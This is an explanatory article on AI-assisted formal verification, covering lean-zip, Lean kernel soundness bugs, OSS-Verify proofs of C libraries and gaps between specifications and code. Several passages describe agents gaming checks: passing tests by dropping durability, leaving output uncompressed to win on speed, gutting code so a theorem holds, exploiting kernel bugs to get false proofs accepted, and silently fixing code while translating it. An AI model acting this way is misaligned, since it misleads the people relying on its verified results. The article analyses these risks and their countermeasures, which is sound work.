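*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that agents have since made a long series of changes to speed up lean-zip, with Lean rechecking the proof after each one. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust library took 5.77 seconds. Other highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

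The proof makes it safer for agents to try unusual optimisations without a person checking each one for lost data. Lorica contrasts this with a case where an agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing data reliably, and the database still passed its tests. The round-trip theorem would block the equivalent change in lean-zip.

The theorem wouldn't block every bad change. DEFLATE allows a compressor to store data uncompressed, so an agent rewarded only for speed could leave every file uncompressed. The result would satisfy the theorem and remain a valid zlib file. The benchmark therefore has to measure output size as well as speed, and the project has to keep testing the format.

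### Searching the proved library for bugs

In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing. The author removed the theorems, documentation and bindings to the C library, then gave the remaining Lean code to a Claude agent. The author didn't tell Claude that the code came with proofs, because it might then give up early.

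Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They started from 359 sample files and tested six parts of the library: compressing data, decompressing raw DEFLATE and gzip, and extracting ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives. Claude also used tools that detect memory errors while a program runs, two static analyzers, and 48 handmade files based on known attacks on zlib.

After 105,823,818 executions, the fuzzers had found four inputs that caused a crash. Claude found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but there were two bugs elsewhere:

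| Part of the program | Covered by the proofs? | Bug found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Yes | None |
| ZIP archive parser | No, it had no theorems | Denial of service |
| Lean's runtime | No, the proofs assume it is correct | Heap buffer overflow |

The runtime is C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as allocating memory. When a program requests an array of `n` bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If `n` is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then allocates only 23 bytes, and the program can write past them into whatever is next in memory. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but the compiled program has to convert them to machine integers before it can request memory. The same gap between mathematical and machine arithmetic affects LiquidHaskell.

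The overflow existed in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it. It put at risk any Lean program that let an outsider choose the size of such a request, regardless of what had been proved about the program. According to the post, a fix had been proposed but the Lean developers had not yet merged it.

The denial of service occurred because the archive parser used the size given in a ZIP file's header without checking it. The header of a tiny file could list a size of several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory trying to allocate that much. The `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the size of the file. That check would also have stopped the malicious ZIP file from reaching the runtime bug, although other Lean programs would still have been vulnerable.

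The post first describes the stripped code as purely verified, but later acknowledges that the archive parser never had any theorems. A reader who sees "verified library" on a project page could easily make the same mistake. The *lean-zip* page on Morrison's GitHub account (kim-em) lists two more weaknesses outside the theorem. The functions that decompress data piece by piece have no output limit, and a local attacker might redirect an extracted file by replacing a directory at the right moment. Lean's standard library lacks the operations needed to prevent this attack.

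### What the clean result is evidence for

Fuzzing found no memory errors in over 100 million runs, which is impressive but barely tests the round-trip theorem. Fuzzers of this kind detect crashes and memory errors, so they would miss a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing. The memory safety comes mostly from the Lean language, which checks array accesses at run time or requires a proof that they are in bounds. Even the archive parser, which had no theorems, had no memory errors in its own code.

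C doesn't provide this protection. The change list in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* includes two recently fixed buffer overflows. In one, a function could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. But nobody ran the same fuzzing campaign on the C library, so the study doesn't show how much safer the Lean version is.

The post compares its findings with those of a 2011 study that tested C compilers on random programs. That study found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a C compiler developed with Rocq, but none in its verified optimisations. Testers of the compression library likewise found bugs only outside the proofs.

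### A false proof that the kernel accepted

The kernel is also part of the trusted base, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) gives the history. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar had produced the proof with help from AI, and it contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a proposition from which every other follows. The Lean developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

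In certain complicated definitions of data types, the kernel failed to check the type of one part. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this, because Lean's front end checks the same part before the kernel receives it. An attacker had to write a metaprogram, which is Lean code that generates other Lean code and can send definitions directly to the kernel. The bug gives no reason to doubt proofs written in good faith. But coding agents can also write metaprograms, and an agent that found such a bug could use it to make the kernel accept whatever its user had asked it to prove, even if it was false.

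Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources, did not stop the attack by itself. An old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, had also accepted the Collatz proof. The release notes for the repaired version of Lean, 4.32.2, therefore advise people who handle untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well (Lean, 2026).

Nanoda had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier, and the proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggests that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

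### Are independent kernels worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, considers the episode evidence against independent checkers. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knows of no case where such a checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Independent checking requires a system such as Lean to store complete proofs, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare has broken down too.

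Paulson prefers a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursive data types, and the July bug was in their implementation. Isabelle constructs such types and functions from a few basic axioms outside its kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't introduce a contradiction. This approach takes much more work from the system's developers, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well.

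De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the same events, because the attack needed separate bugs in two programs. After the report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda would have caught. This is good evidence that a second kernel helps. It doesn't quite answer Paulson, though, because people found these mistakes by searching for them rather than by running nanoda on someone's proof.

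The protection is incomplete because independent kernels can have related bugs. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the July bug because its developers had copied that part of the official design. Later Lean release notes describe another bug in the official kernel, and nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited it. Lean4lean was probably unaffected by this second bug. Running several kernels is worthwhile, but their agreement is weaker evidence if an attacker can test a proof against all of them in advance.

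### Kernels with their own proofs

*Lean4Lean* (2024) lists three defences against mistakes in a proof checker: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. By October 2026, Lean had begun to use formal verification. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a proof-checking kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is contradictory. Con-leche is also faster than the official kernel by one measure, using 31% fewer instructions to check Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

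The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the argument is partly circular. A bug in the official kernel could have hidden a mistake in con-leche. This seems unlikely to happen by accident, and other kernels can recheck the proof.

Like lean-zip, Con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that a bug there can affect proofs as well as programs. The security company found an error in the function that extracts part of a string and used it to make Lean 4.33.1 display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The error was not in the kernel's rules, and version 4.34.0 fixes it.

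To guard against such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A proof that passes both versions would be wrong only if the Lean and Rust compilers or runtimes failed in the same way. Lean 4.35.0 can run both versions, along with the kernels nanoda and lean4lean, with a single command, `lake check --paranoid`. De Moura warns that the current method is too slow for the largest projects, some of which exceed 10 million lines.

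Running this command on lean-zip would give someone very good reason to believe the round-trip theorem. It would not protect them from the April overflow, because the finished program runs on Lean's ordinary runtime no matter which kernels have checked its proofs.

### A decompressor for Zstandard

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (July 2026) describes a smaller project of the same kind, a Lean decompressor for Zstandard by the programmer Adam Langley. Zstandard is a newer format that is very fast and often compresses better than gzip. Langley wrote the decompressor partly to find out whether language models had made dependent types practical for ordinary programming.

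The types record facts that other programs leave in comments. One function reads `n` bytes from a file and has roughly this type:

```
readExact : Stream → (n : Nat) → IO {ba : ByteArray // ba.size = n}
```

The part in braces is a byte array together with a proof that its length is `n`. (`IO` marks a function that performs input or output, and this one can also fail.) Elsewhere, the program reads a block that consists of one repeated byte and takes the byte at index 0, which is safe only if the block isn't empty. The type of `readExact` guarantees that the array is as long as the block's stated size, and a two-line theorem shows that the size is always 1 for this kind of block. Lean can then prove that the index is valid, so the program doesn't need to check it at run time.

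Langley also had models prove a harder theorem about the table that Zstandard uses to decode symbols. Each row of the table is a state, which gives a symbol, the number of bits to read next, and a starting number to add to those bits. The sum is the next state. In Langley's example with 16 states, the symbol B has five of them, which lead to these ranges:

| State for B | Bits to read | Possible next states |
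|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0–1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2–3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4–7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8–11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12–15 |

The ranges cover all 16 states without overlapping, so exactly one of B's states leads to any given next state. The theorem shows this for every symbol and every table that the program builds. It also shows that the table has the right size, that each symbol has the right number of states, and that the next state is always a valid row. A fast decoding loop relies on these facts.

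Langley says that several models could prove the theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. For comparison, the engineers who verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. The models did have to rewrite some of Langley's table-building code in a style easier to reason about.

The theorem still doesn't determine the format. If we swap two rows of the table that belong to different symbols, all four properties remain true, but the program will decode real Zstandard files incorrectly. Langley's unit tests can catch this, because the standard includes three sample tables that show the correct order. Three examples can't cover every table, so a stronger theorem would show that the program's tables follow a formal version of the standard's construction rules.

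The decompressor is ten times slower than the usual `zstd` program. Langley presents it as a learning exercise and made no serious attempt to compete on speed, so this result doesn't show how fast Lean code can be. The optimised lean-zip is faster than at least one Rust library. Langley also chose not to publish the code, so nobody else can recheck the proofs. Morrison's account has a separate, public decompressor, *lean-zstd*, which kim-em describes as having formal specifications and correctness proofs.

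### A processor interpreter in Rocq

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had an agent build an interpreter for RISC-V, a family of processor instructions. The interpreter imitates a processor and supports the 47 instructions of a basic version of RISC-V. Claude Opus 4.7 received descriptions of the instructions from the official manual and wrote the specifications, the program and the proofs in 30 minutes without human help, using about 21 million tokens.

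The agent put as much of the program as possible into pure functions, which it wrote and verified in Rocq. This came to 1,859 lines, of which 922 were specifications and proofs. A tool then translated the functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 unverified lines for input, output and similar tasks. The program therefore doesn't use Lean's runtime, but its users have to trust the translation tool and a C++ compiler instead. The tool turns Rocq's unlimited integers into 64-bit ones, which is safe here only because the values always fit.

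The JALR instruction jumps to an address and saves the place to return to. The agent proved that JALR saves the right return address, that the target address follows the manual's formula and is always even, and that nothing else changes. The last property matters because an instruction could jump correctly and still corrupt an unrelated register.

However, the agent wrote both the code and the theorems from its own reading of the manual. The theorem about the new address uses the same helper function as the code, so a mistake in that function would affect both. The separate proof that the address is even would catch some of these mistakes but not, for example, an error in how the function handles very large addresses.

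Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, and the agent failed to finish in the same 30 minutes. When Dafny's solver timed out, the agent had little information about the cause and kept trying variations. Rocq showed the agent exactly which part of a proof remained. Fang and Xiong conclude that this makes Rocq better suited to agents, but they report only one run with each system. Lean also displays the unfinished parts of a proof, yet models did considerably better in Dafny than in Lean on AlgoVeri's textbook algorithms.

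The finished interpreter passed 265 tests covering all 47 instructions, then ran on 98.2 million fuzzing inputs over 12 hours without crashing or hanging. The result is reassuring about the 88 unverified lines and the translation. But the absence of hangs is hard to interpret, because a faithful interpreter should run forever on a program that keeps jumping to the same instruction, unless something limits the number of steps.

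Neither kind of test is a strong check on whether the interpreter follows the manual. A language model generated the 265 tests, so it could have repeated a misreading already in the code and the theorems. The fuzzer would not detect a wrong number in a register. Running the same programs on a real RISC-V processor and comparing the registers after each instruction would reveal both kinds of error.

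## Proofs that 123 open-source libraries do not crash

Lean-zip and the RISC-V interpreter were new programs, written in languages designed for proofs. Most software in use is older code in languages such as C, and rewriting it would be impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a joint project with the startup Theorem to prove properties of existing libraries. Claude proved that 239 small test programs, which together use 123 open-source libraries, do not crash on any input below a size limit. People wrote most of the libraries, and Claude wrote the proofs, fixes for the bugs it found, and a separate Python interpreter with its own proof.

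### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

A proof needs a specification, and most C libraries don't have a formal one. Many do have a fuzz harness, a short function that receives bytes from a fuzzer and passes them to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously runs such harnesses on open-source software. A fuzzer can only show that a harness didn't crash on the inputs it tried. Anthropic and Theorem used each harness as a specification by having Claude prove that it never crashes.

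Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method, which they call OSS-Verify, and criticise it with the help of an invented library that reads data in pieces. In simplified form, the library's harness is:

```
h = h_open(input, n)       // n is the length of the input
if h is not NULL:
    h_read(h, buf, 64)     // copy up to 64 bytes into buf
    h_close(h)
```

OSS-Verify first compiles the harness and the library into a single RISC-V program. The program is statically linked, so one file contains all the code it needs, including the parts of the standard C library it uses.

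The compiler also adds run-time checks called sanitizers. At the machine level, a program that reads past the end of a buffer often just receives whatever is next in memory and carries on. AddressSanitizer stops the program at an invalid memory access, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer stops it at operations whose result the C standard leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero. Silent errors therefore become crashes, and a proof that the program never crashes covers them too. (AddressSanitizer can miss an access that lands far outside its own buffer but inside another valid one, and the theorem can inherit this gap.)

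Next, OSS-Verify combines the program with two formal models from Theorem. One describes what each RISC-V instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. The other describes how Linux may respond when a program asks it for something. A generator produces the theorem from these, and nobody writes any part of it by hand:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
and every system response and memory layout that the models allow:
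  the program exits normally
```

A normal exit rules out a crash, a memory error, a failed assertion and running forever. Fuzzing can't rule out running forever, because a fuzzer can't be certain whether a loop is endless or just slow.

Some harnesses also check results. A harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original. Proving that this harness never crashes also proves that decompression recovers the original input, which was lean-zip's main theorem.

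Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

### From a failed proof to a patch

If the harness can reach a bug, the theorem is false and cannot be proved. Claude then patches the library, the generator produces a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tries to prove it. Lim and colleagues report that the project found hundreds of bugs this way. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in the XML-reading library libexpat.

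Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because each run takes a long time. Suppose a library allocates a 128-byte record for every byte of input and computes the total size in a 32-bit integer. At 33,554,432 bytes of input, the total, 2³², wraps around to zero. With a slightly longer input, the library allocates a tiny block and writes millions of records past its end. The theorem covers every length up to 64 MB, so Claude couldn't prove it without dealing with this case.

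An agent that is allowed to edit the program can make the theorem true by removing whatever might crash. For example, Claude could have changed `h_read` to return without reading anything. To discourage this, the set-up penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit. For a careful repair to `h_read`, Claude might prove that the function behaves as before except when the old version would have read out of bounds. It could not prove this for a version that never reads anything, because that version would change the result of almost every call.

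The final theorem applies to the patched library. People who use the original still have the bug until the maintainers adopt the patch.

### Why prove machine code

A proof about source code, as with lean-zip and the RISC-V interpreter, applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. OSS-Verify's theorems are about the compiled instructions. If the compiler mistranslates a loop, a proof that those instructions never crash has to account for the mistake.

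The proof also covers everything else in the file, so a machine-code proof about lean-zip would have had to deal with the runtime overflow reported in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The instruction model describes the processor's arithmetic, in which large sums wrap around, so it avoids LiquidHaskell's gap between mathematical and machine integers.

| | Proof about source code | OSS-Verify's proof about machine code |
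|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Runtime and standard library | Usually trusted | Covered by the proof |
| Processor and operating system | Trusted | Trusted to behave as the models describe |
| Statement of the theorem | Trusted | Trusted, including the harness |
| Proof checker | Trusted | Trusted |

Trusting the proof checker includes trusting the machine that runs it and the OCaml compiler that built it.

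The formal models used in proofs can be wrong as well. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a similar project, in which agents proved a theorem about the RISC-V machine code of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model, which is written in Sail, a language for describing processors. If the bug in the model had gone unnoticed, the theorem would have been about a processor that behaves differently from real ones.

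Most users still have to trust the compiler. OSS-Verify's theorems apply to RISC-V programs built with sanitizers, but nearly all personal computers and servers have x86 or ARM processors. The proofs don't cover the copies of a library on those machines, which come from a different run of a compiler and may include code written specially for those processors. The proofs are still useful to these users, because a bug in shared C code would normally affect every version.

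Proofs about x86 programs are harder because the instruction set is more complicated to model. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have started work on such proofs. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents what the companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof about a Linux process running a statically linked 64-bit x86 program with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Leip adds that working with binaries also covers programs from many languages and compilers, as well as hand-optimised machine code.

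### Six hundred thousand lines for one test

According to OpenNET, the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. A typical program in the project has 18,000 instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the project's output at a billion lines. That figure may include abandoned attempts, since 239 proofs of typical size would total about 143 million lines.

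Machine code makes proofs long because it lacks the structure of the source. In C, a list is a single object with a type. In machine code, it is a set of addresses, and the proof has to track which bytes belong to the list and show that each instruction leaves the other bytes alone. The xv6 proof is even longer per instruction, with 1.6 million lines for 8,725 instructions, or about 183 lines each. It has to handle concurrency, and its theorem covers what the system does, not only whether it crashes.

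Nobody needs to read these proofs, but generating them uses a lot of tokens. Lim and colleagues say the main things to improve include this token use and the lack of proof reuse between libraries that share dependencies.

Updates add work, because a theorem about exact machine code no longer applies once the library changes or a compiler upgrade produces different instructions. Claude can probably adapt much of the old proof, but the kernel has to check a new one. Lean-zip's agents also had to keep their proof valid after each change, but a new version of the Lean compiler wouldn't change what their theorem is about.

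### One way of using a library

A fuzz harness usually makes a fixed series of calls, and the theorem covers only those. Lim and colleagues' invented library contains a bug that its harness can't reach:

```
h_read(h, buf, len):
    if h.pos ≥ h.cap: return 0        // nothing left to read
    if len > h.cap: len = h.cap       // should be h.cap − h.pos
    copy len bytes from h.data + h.pos into buf
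    h.pos = h.pos + len
    return len
```

`cap` is the length of the data and `pos` is the current position. The function limits each request to `cap`, but the limit should be the number of bytes remaining, `cap - pos`. Suppose a program opens 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at position 40 and ends at position 80, 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, from position 0, where the total and the remainder are the same. So the theorem is true, but the library is still unsafe in ordinary use.

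To estimate how much of each library the theorems leave out, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs had been released publicly. They counted the share of each library's public functions that its harness calls:

| Library | Purpose | Share of public functions in the fuzz harness |
|---|---|---|
| cgif | Writing GIF images | 100% |
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 33.3% |
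| zstd | Compression | 30.3% |
| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 9.4% |
| cJSON | Reading and writing JSON | 6.5% |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% |

These shares probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because a single call that parses a document can run a large part of a library's internal code, which is the code most exposed to attackers. But they can also overstate coverage, because a harness may call every function but in only one order. The cJSON proof may well cover the most dangerous part of that library, though a label such as "cJSON is verified" would still be misleading.

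Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fixed calls with a "verification harness", in which the input bytes also determine which functions are called and in what order. The harness skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading after closing. For the invented library, some inputs then produce two reads in a row, so the attempted proof fails, as it should. An agentic workflow wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the researchers checked them by hand. On average, the new harnesses call 89.3% of the public functions. The group found some new bugs just by fuzzing the libraries with these harnesses.

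Nobody has yet proved these harnesses free of crashes. A proof about one read can follow the program from start to finish, but a proof about any number of calls needs an invariant that holds after each call. In the example, the invariant is that `pos` never exceeds `cap`, and the faulty line breaks it. In a real library, the invariant would have to describe every data structure that persists between calls.

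Writing a harness that covers every legal use is also difficult. In the paper's example, the harness computes the length of each read as a remainder after division by 64, so it reads at most 63 bytes and never fills the 64-byte buffer, even though a full read is legal and is what the fuzz harness requests. It also stores the length of the data in one byte, so it never opens more than 255 bytes. A proof about this harness would not cover many well-behaved programs.

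### The edges of the model

Because of the 64 MB limit, the proof can miss the same kind of bug that the large inputs revealed. If the records in the earlier example took 32 bytes each instead of 128, the total would wrap around only at about 134 MB of input, so the theorem would be true even though the code could still overflow. According to Lim and colleagues, the limit is a setting, so Anthropic and Theorem could raise it, but Claude would have to repeat the proof.

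The model also assumes a single thread, static linking and fixed memory. Many bugs in real servers occur when two threads change the same data at once, which a model with one thread can't represent. Most Linux programs use dynamic linking, so they load their libraries when they start and may get a different version from the one in the proof. The model assumes too that the hardware works as designed, but in real machines a fault can change a bit in memory.

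### A Python interpreter with a proof

To prove a stronger property than not crashing, Claude wrote a new program, an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python. A proof in Verus shows that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python implementation, behaves. Python's reference manual is in English, so this formal description is part of the trusted base. If the description contains an error, the interpreter could be wrong and still provably match it.

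To check for such errors, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and that the rest were known edge cases. The results therefore differed for roughly 850 programs. If the proof is right, the verified interpreter always follows the description, so the description must differ from CPython on these programs.

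The 99.95% rate of agreement applies to the programs that the random generator tends to produce. Programs written by people use features in different proportions, so their rate could be higher or lower. The disagreements were known edge cases, so a user can check whether a program depends on one of them.

Random tests can miss a bug that a proof would catch. In Rust, dividing the smallest 64-bit integer by −1 overflows, because the answer is one larger than the largest 64-bit integer. If an interpreter stores numbers as 64-bit integers and doesn't handle this case, it is wrong for a single pair of numbers, which a random generator will almost never pick. A verifier has to cover every pair, so the missing case leaves an obligation it can't prove.

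### Errors that never cause a crash

One way to repair `h_read` would be to limit each request correctly but always copy from the start of the data:

```
if len > h.cap − h.pos: len = h.cap − h.pos
copy len bytes from h.data into buf
```

This version never reads outside the data, so it would pass even a verification harness that allowed every legal series of calls. But every read after the first returns the wrong bytes. This is the same mistake as a `get` that always returns the first element of a list, and a no-crash theorem catches it only if the harness compares the output with the right answer. Such a theorem can also miss an absent permission check, because a file server can delete a stranger's documents on request without a memory error and exit normally.

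Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) studies errors of this kind. A logic bug is behavior that breaks the rules a program is supposed to follow, which are often unwritten. Automated tools mostly detect failures such as crashes, which logic bugs rarely cause. The study tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, first on known bugs and then on current software.

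Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, lists findings in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra (an open-source security component for chips) and eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. Before Linux runs an eBPF program, a verifier checks the code and rejects it if it might be unsafe. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that Claude found more than 100 flaws in this verifier. A verifier that wrongly accepts an unsafe program finishes normally with the wrong answer, so a proof that the verifier never crashes would not rule out such a flaw.

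The Rust bug is a soundness bug in a type checker that millions of programs depend on. Rust's compiler is supposed to guarantee that code without the keyword `unsafe` never touches invalid memory. Claude tried to prove this guarantee and found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program, with no `unsafe` code, that reads memory after freeing it. The compiler had accepted programs like this for more than seven years. A bug of this kind wouldn't affect the library proofs, because they are about the compiler's output. The proof of the Python interpreter is about Rust source code, so it does rely on the compiler, but nothing suggests that the interpreter contains the pattern that triggers the bug.

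According to Faisal, the simplest methods in the study, code review by an agent and informal correctness proofs, worked best. In an informal proof, the model argues in ordinary language that a program is correct and treats each step it can't justify as a possible bug. OSS-Verify also finds bugs through failed proofs, but an informal proof doesn't need a formal specification, because the model can work from rules it infers from the code, such as "only the owner may delete a file". However, no kernel checks the argument, so a model that finds nothing wrong may have overlooked a bug or inferred the wrong rule.

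Formal proofs can also cover security rules if someone states them precisely. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents used Lean to prove security properties of the ARM machine code for `libsignal`, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs came to about 6.5 million lines. They depend on about 26,000 lines that model the processor and define "secure", and Lean's kernel can't check whether that model and those definitions are right.

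## Who checks that the right thing was proved

Definitions need more scrutiny when a language model writes them along with the proofs. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, described one such case, in which he used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The model worked in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. The work led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions, errors that appear only when parallel tasks run in certain orders.

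In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs are real but argue that the exercise doesn't show that the SDK is correct. A proof shows that a theorem follows from definitions and assumptions. For the theorem to hold of the SDK, the formal model (the Lean or TLA+ description of the code) has to behave like the code, and the specification has to express what the developers want. If Claude writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, either can be wrong without causing an error.

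Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress the part that needs experts. Cherny has a commercial interest too, since his employer sells Claude. Tolmach and Klaus's argument is still sound. Suppose Claude's formal model leaves out an error path. During a bug hunt, this may produce a false alarm, and a developer who tries to reproduce the bug in the real code will notice the mistake. A successful proof gives the developer no bug to reproduce, so the omission stays hidden. A formal model can therefore be accurate enough to find 16 bugs but not accurate enough to prove that there are no others.

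Such omissions are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models describe real systems in TLA+. Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. For the database etcd, which uses a protocol called Raft to keep copies of its data in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In a description of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates servers, a model stored votes in a set. If a server votes for A and later for B, the set keeps both votes, but the real code replaces the first with the second. A proof based on the set could therefore rely on a vote that the real system has discarded.

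### A proved design with a faulty implementation

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, found a bug of this kind in its own code. Monad fixes the order of transactions before running them, so it must ensure that each account can still pay the fee when its transaction runs. A rule therefore stops most transactions from spending the last 10 coins in an account. In July 2025, the company spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that, under this rule, accounts can pay the fee for every accepted transaction.

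The C++ code that enforced the rule still had a bug, which crashed a computer on the test network. Monad runs transactions in parallel on provisional balances, and repeats a transaction if a balance it relied on has changed. The new code read a balance without properly recording that the transaction relied on it. The proof was about a formal model of the rule, and that model left out this mechanism. Category Labs later proved that the C++ function matches the formal model, and reports that this second proof would have exposed the bug.

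The company also tested whether language models could find its past bugs:

| Bug | Ordinary review | With formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Balance check in C++ | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it repeatedly | Claude Opus 4.8 found it when looking for a counterexample to the formal specification |
| Delayed change to the reserve, in a design document | Claude Opus 4.6 missed it; GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 found it | Claude Opus 4.6 found it while attempting a proof |
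| Invalid memory access in C++ | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it | Category Labs found it while proving the code |

A formal specification was not enough by itself for the balance check. Claude first had to sketch a proof on paper, and its proof was invalid. It found the bug only when asked for a counterexample. Category Labs has often seen agents spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample as soon as someone asks for one. Its engineers now write the specification, have an agent look for counterexamples, fix the design, and attempt a proof only when the agent finds none.

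There were only a handful of trials, and Category Labs itself considers the sample too small for firm conclusions. The reported trials also don't include a search for counterexamples to the same rule written in plain English, so asking for counterexamples may have mattered more than using a formal language.

The memory bug shows how much a proof depends on the formal model. The function hashed two neighbouring 32-byte arrays as one 64-byte block by reading past the end of the first array into the second. The C++ standard forbids this even though the two arrays are always adjacent in memory, and a compiler may assume that it never happens. In a small demonstration, Category Labs wrote a loop that ran from one array into the next and set the first number there to 0. The optimised program changed the number in memory but returned its old value, 123. Under a formal model that treated memory as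 one long row of bytes, the function would have been proved correct.

### Translating Rust into Lean by fixed rules

Using a conventional program to translate code into a formal model narrows the gap between them. The program applies the same rules to every input, so correcting a faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. A language model isn't guaranteed to apply the same rules each time, and it may also fix bugs in the code as it translates. *PastaLean* (2026) warns that a language model may turn incorrect Python into correct Lean, so its system for verifying Python uses fixed rules.

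Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe such a repair in mathematics in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement about a polynomial, in which the polynomial was factored wrongly, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model found the right factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted without ever checking the original argument. Similarly, a model translating the faulty `h_read`, which limited each read to the length of the data instead of the number of bytes remaining, might write the correct limit without mentioning the change.

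Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), also at Runtime Verification, describe a translation from Rust to Lean by fixed rules in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. They applied it to eight pieces of cryptographic Rust code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, which help produce short proofs that a computation ran correctly. A tool called Charon first converts the Rust compiler's internal representation of a program into a simpler typed language. Aeneas then turns each Rust function into a Lean function. Rust's ownership rules guarantee that no other part of the program is changing the same data, so Aeneas can replace code that modifies data in place with functions that return new values, and the proofs don't have to track memory addresses.

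A second translator, Hax, produces Lean code in a similar style. One of its inputs was a Plonky3 function that decides how far to shrink some data in each round of a protocol. Without an optional argument that can lower the result further, the function is:

```
shrink(current, target, max):
    d = current - target
    if d < max: return d
    else:       return max
```

The Rust numbers are unsigned, so the subtraction fails if `target` is larger than `current`. The Lean version makes this explicit:

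```
shrink current target max =
  match current - target with
  | ok d   => if d < max then ok d else ok max
  | fail e => fail e
  | div    => div
```

Every translated operation can return a value (`ok`), crash (`fail`) or run forever (`div`). A hand-written formal model could easily use ordinary subtraction and leave out the possibility of a crash.

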